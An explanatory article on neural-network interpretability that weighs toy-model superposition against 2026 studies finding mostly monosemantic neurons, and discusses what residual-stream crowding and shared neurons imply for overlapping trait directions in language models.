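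The test is lenient. If 100 features are represented by unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, neighbors are 3.6 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.998. Switching on one feature at full strength gives a reading of 1 for that feature and 0.998 for each neighbor. The squared errors on the 99 inactive features add up to 49, or to 24 if a ReLU removes the negative readings. A network that stored nothing would have a total squared error of 1.

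The changed loss doesn't require the features' directions to differ. If all 100 features pointed the same way and only the target were active, the target's reading would still be exact.

Critics of the experiment similarly argued that storing many features is easy and that the difficulty lies in reading them with little interference. Researchers who had tried almost the same loss for another purpose found that it made the task unrealistically easy because it ignored inactive features. The reply was that language models may have effective ways of coping with a lot of interference. For instance, a step that picks out the largest reading would discard all the smaller false ones.

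The pretraining loss falls between these extremes. It depends only on the probability the model gives the correct next token, but the probabilities of all tokens must add up to one, so raising the score of a wrong token lowers the probability of the correct one. A large false reading can therefore raise the loss substantially, while a small one may barely change it. If so, the toy model exaggerates how much many slight overlaps between a trait and rare features raise the loss. It describes large overlaps between traits better, provided that confusing the traits would lead the model to predict different words.

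### Polysemantic neurons as evidence

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Elhage and colleagues considered consistency with observations of these neurons the best validation of their original toy model. The paper also warns against treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

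Ordinary arithmetic can also produce polysemantic neurons. A network can multiply two numbers x and y by computing

(x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

which gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6 for the numbers 3 and 2. A neuron that helps to compute the first term responds when either number is large. It looks polysemantic, although the network represents only two quantities and has no need to pack them together.

Some neurons may track a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognize. A neuron for entropy in a physical system might become more active when a gas warms up and also when two gases mix. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics could easily conclude that the neuron responds to two unrelated things.

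### The neuron studies of 2026

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In one famous example, an image model seemed to spread a car feature across neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, thought it was storing the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that could serve as this kind of evidence.

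Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. The new version had the same size and training data but used later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which suggests that a shortage of neurons had not made the original layer hard to interpret.

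For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak and on what the auditor counts as one job. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat", which wasn't visible in the analysis tool because it covered only the preceding text.

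*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is an informal essay, and Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more detailed measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small networks, or experts. The researchers tested three things:

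- **How many neurons matter at once.** Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- **How many roles each neuron has.** They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
- **Whether a short description is enough.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model with only that description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage, compared with random text.

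Random text is an easy comparison, so the 95% doesn't show that the descriptions distinguish closely related meanings. This would matter for traits, since a description such as "friendly tone" might not distinguish warmth from flattery. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it activate. They interpreted these additions with a tool called the J-lens and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

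One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how the two approaches differ. It is active in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but its output serves only to add "John".

Shone and Dunlap's 1% is the share of sampled cases in which one output mixes unrelated concepts, and Cammarata's 2% to 4% is the share of neuron poles that nobody has yet explained, so the two figures measure different things. They still suggest the same conclusion, as does the earlier *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents.

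### Doubts about clean neurons

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the first test by Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model must keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In every family of ordinary (non-expert) models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
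|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model still needed 21.5% of its neurons, compared with the 7.8% of expert neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap arises because their method left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, they kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how each model assigns tokens to experts.

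These results weaken the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time, but they don't show that neurons have several unrelated functions. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each neuron had only one function. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questions whether the findings extend to unusual text. The kinds of text that testingthewaters would like to see tested include jailbreaks, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and the documents that developers use to shape a model's character. Those are especially relevant to traits, because an audit based on everyday text could easily miss what the neurons behind a persona such as GPT-4o's toxic one do.

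### Why clean neurons do not settle the matter for traits

Researchers extract trait directions from the residual stream, where directions can overlap even if each neuron represents only one feature. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. Figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, but its residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be orthogonal.

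Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in many layers seem to write into one shared space. This suggests that models do little to ease this crowding by using the same direction for different things in different layers.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, likewise expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least for models close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. A method for breaking a model's weights into components also found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas computation in superposition would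 suggest more.

Crowding in the stream can connect unrelated features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that this would happen even with a perfect set of features, because the features would still have to interact through the stream. They call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior interference weights. They also note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, many connections went unused over millions of tokens because the features they linked were never active together.

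Editing a model could activate such a connection. Suppose overlap in the residual stream connects a feature for nervousness to a feature for contract terms, but the nervousness feature is never active in legal text. The connection does no harm in ordinary use. If a developer then steers the model to be nervous on every token, the connection could affect how the model drafts a contract. Measurements of the unedited model would not reveal this effect.

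Even so, crowding alone cannot explain the large cosines between traits. A simpler explanation may be that the traits share neurons. Suppose that no neuron is polysemantic, and that nervousness and carelessness each raise the activity of 100 neurons by the same amount, with 60 of those neurons common to both. If all the neurons' output vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the two trait directions have a cosine of 60/100, or 0.6, which is the value Feng and colleagues measured for this pair. The shared neurons might produce abrupt sentences or exclamation marks, which suit both traits.

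Shone and Dunlap's results on facts make this picture plausible. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If traits work the same way, a developer could strengthen only the 40 neurons that carelessness does not share with nervousness. This would make the model more careless without raising its nervousness reading or producing the abrupt sentences and exclamation marks.

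### If crowded networks learn coarser concepts

Cammarata trained versions of the improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had several neurons for specific cars.

If trait directions follow this pattern, overlap between traits reflects how closely they are related. A small model might have one direction for being nice, and a larger one might divide it into politeness, warmth and generosity. Side effects would then be easier to predict, because an edit to politeness in the small model would also affect warmth but would not be expected to affect an unrelated feature that shares the same space.

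This would overturn only the toy theory's prediction that independent, rarely active features form antipodal pairs. The theory already allows features that are active together to merge or lie side by side when dimensions are scarce.

The car example also conflicts with the toy results for mutually exclusive features. A vehicle is either a van or a sports car, so in the toy model the two should point in opposite directions, but a general car neuron gives them the same direction. The network may group them because they look alike and because later steps can process them the same way. For traits, these similarities could matter more than co-activation. A small model might represent bullying and flattery with a single direction for manipulative behavior, even if speakers seldom do both in the same sentence.

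An overlap based on meaning may be no easier to edit around. If a model used a single coarse direction for both politeness and warmth, a developer could not separate them any more than a merged pair. A developer could still separate two traits that merely share some neurons, although the cosine similarity could be high in both cases.

Features can also be related through a chain of small steps. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A trait direction could grow in the same way, from calm to methodical to dependable, until its two ends had little in common. But such a chain could be proposed after the fact to explain nearly any overlap, including the cosine of 0.64 between outgoing and careless. Testing the idea therefore requires a measure of relatedness that doesn't come from the model, such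 as the human ratings of characters that Geng and colleagues used. Cammarata's evidence about model size comes from image models, and nobody appears to have checked whether trait directions in language models separate as the models grow.
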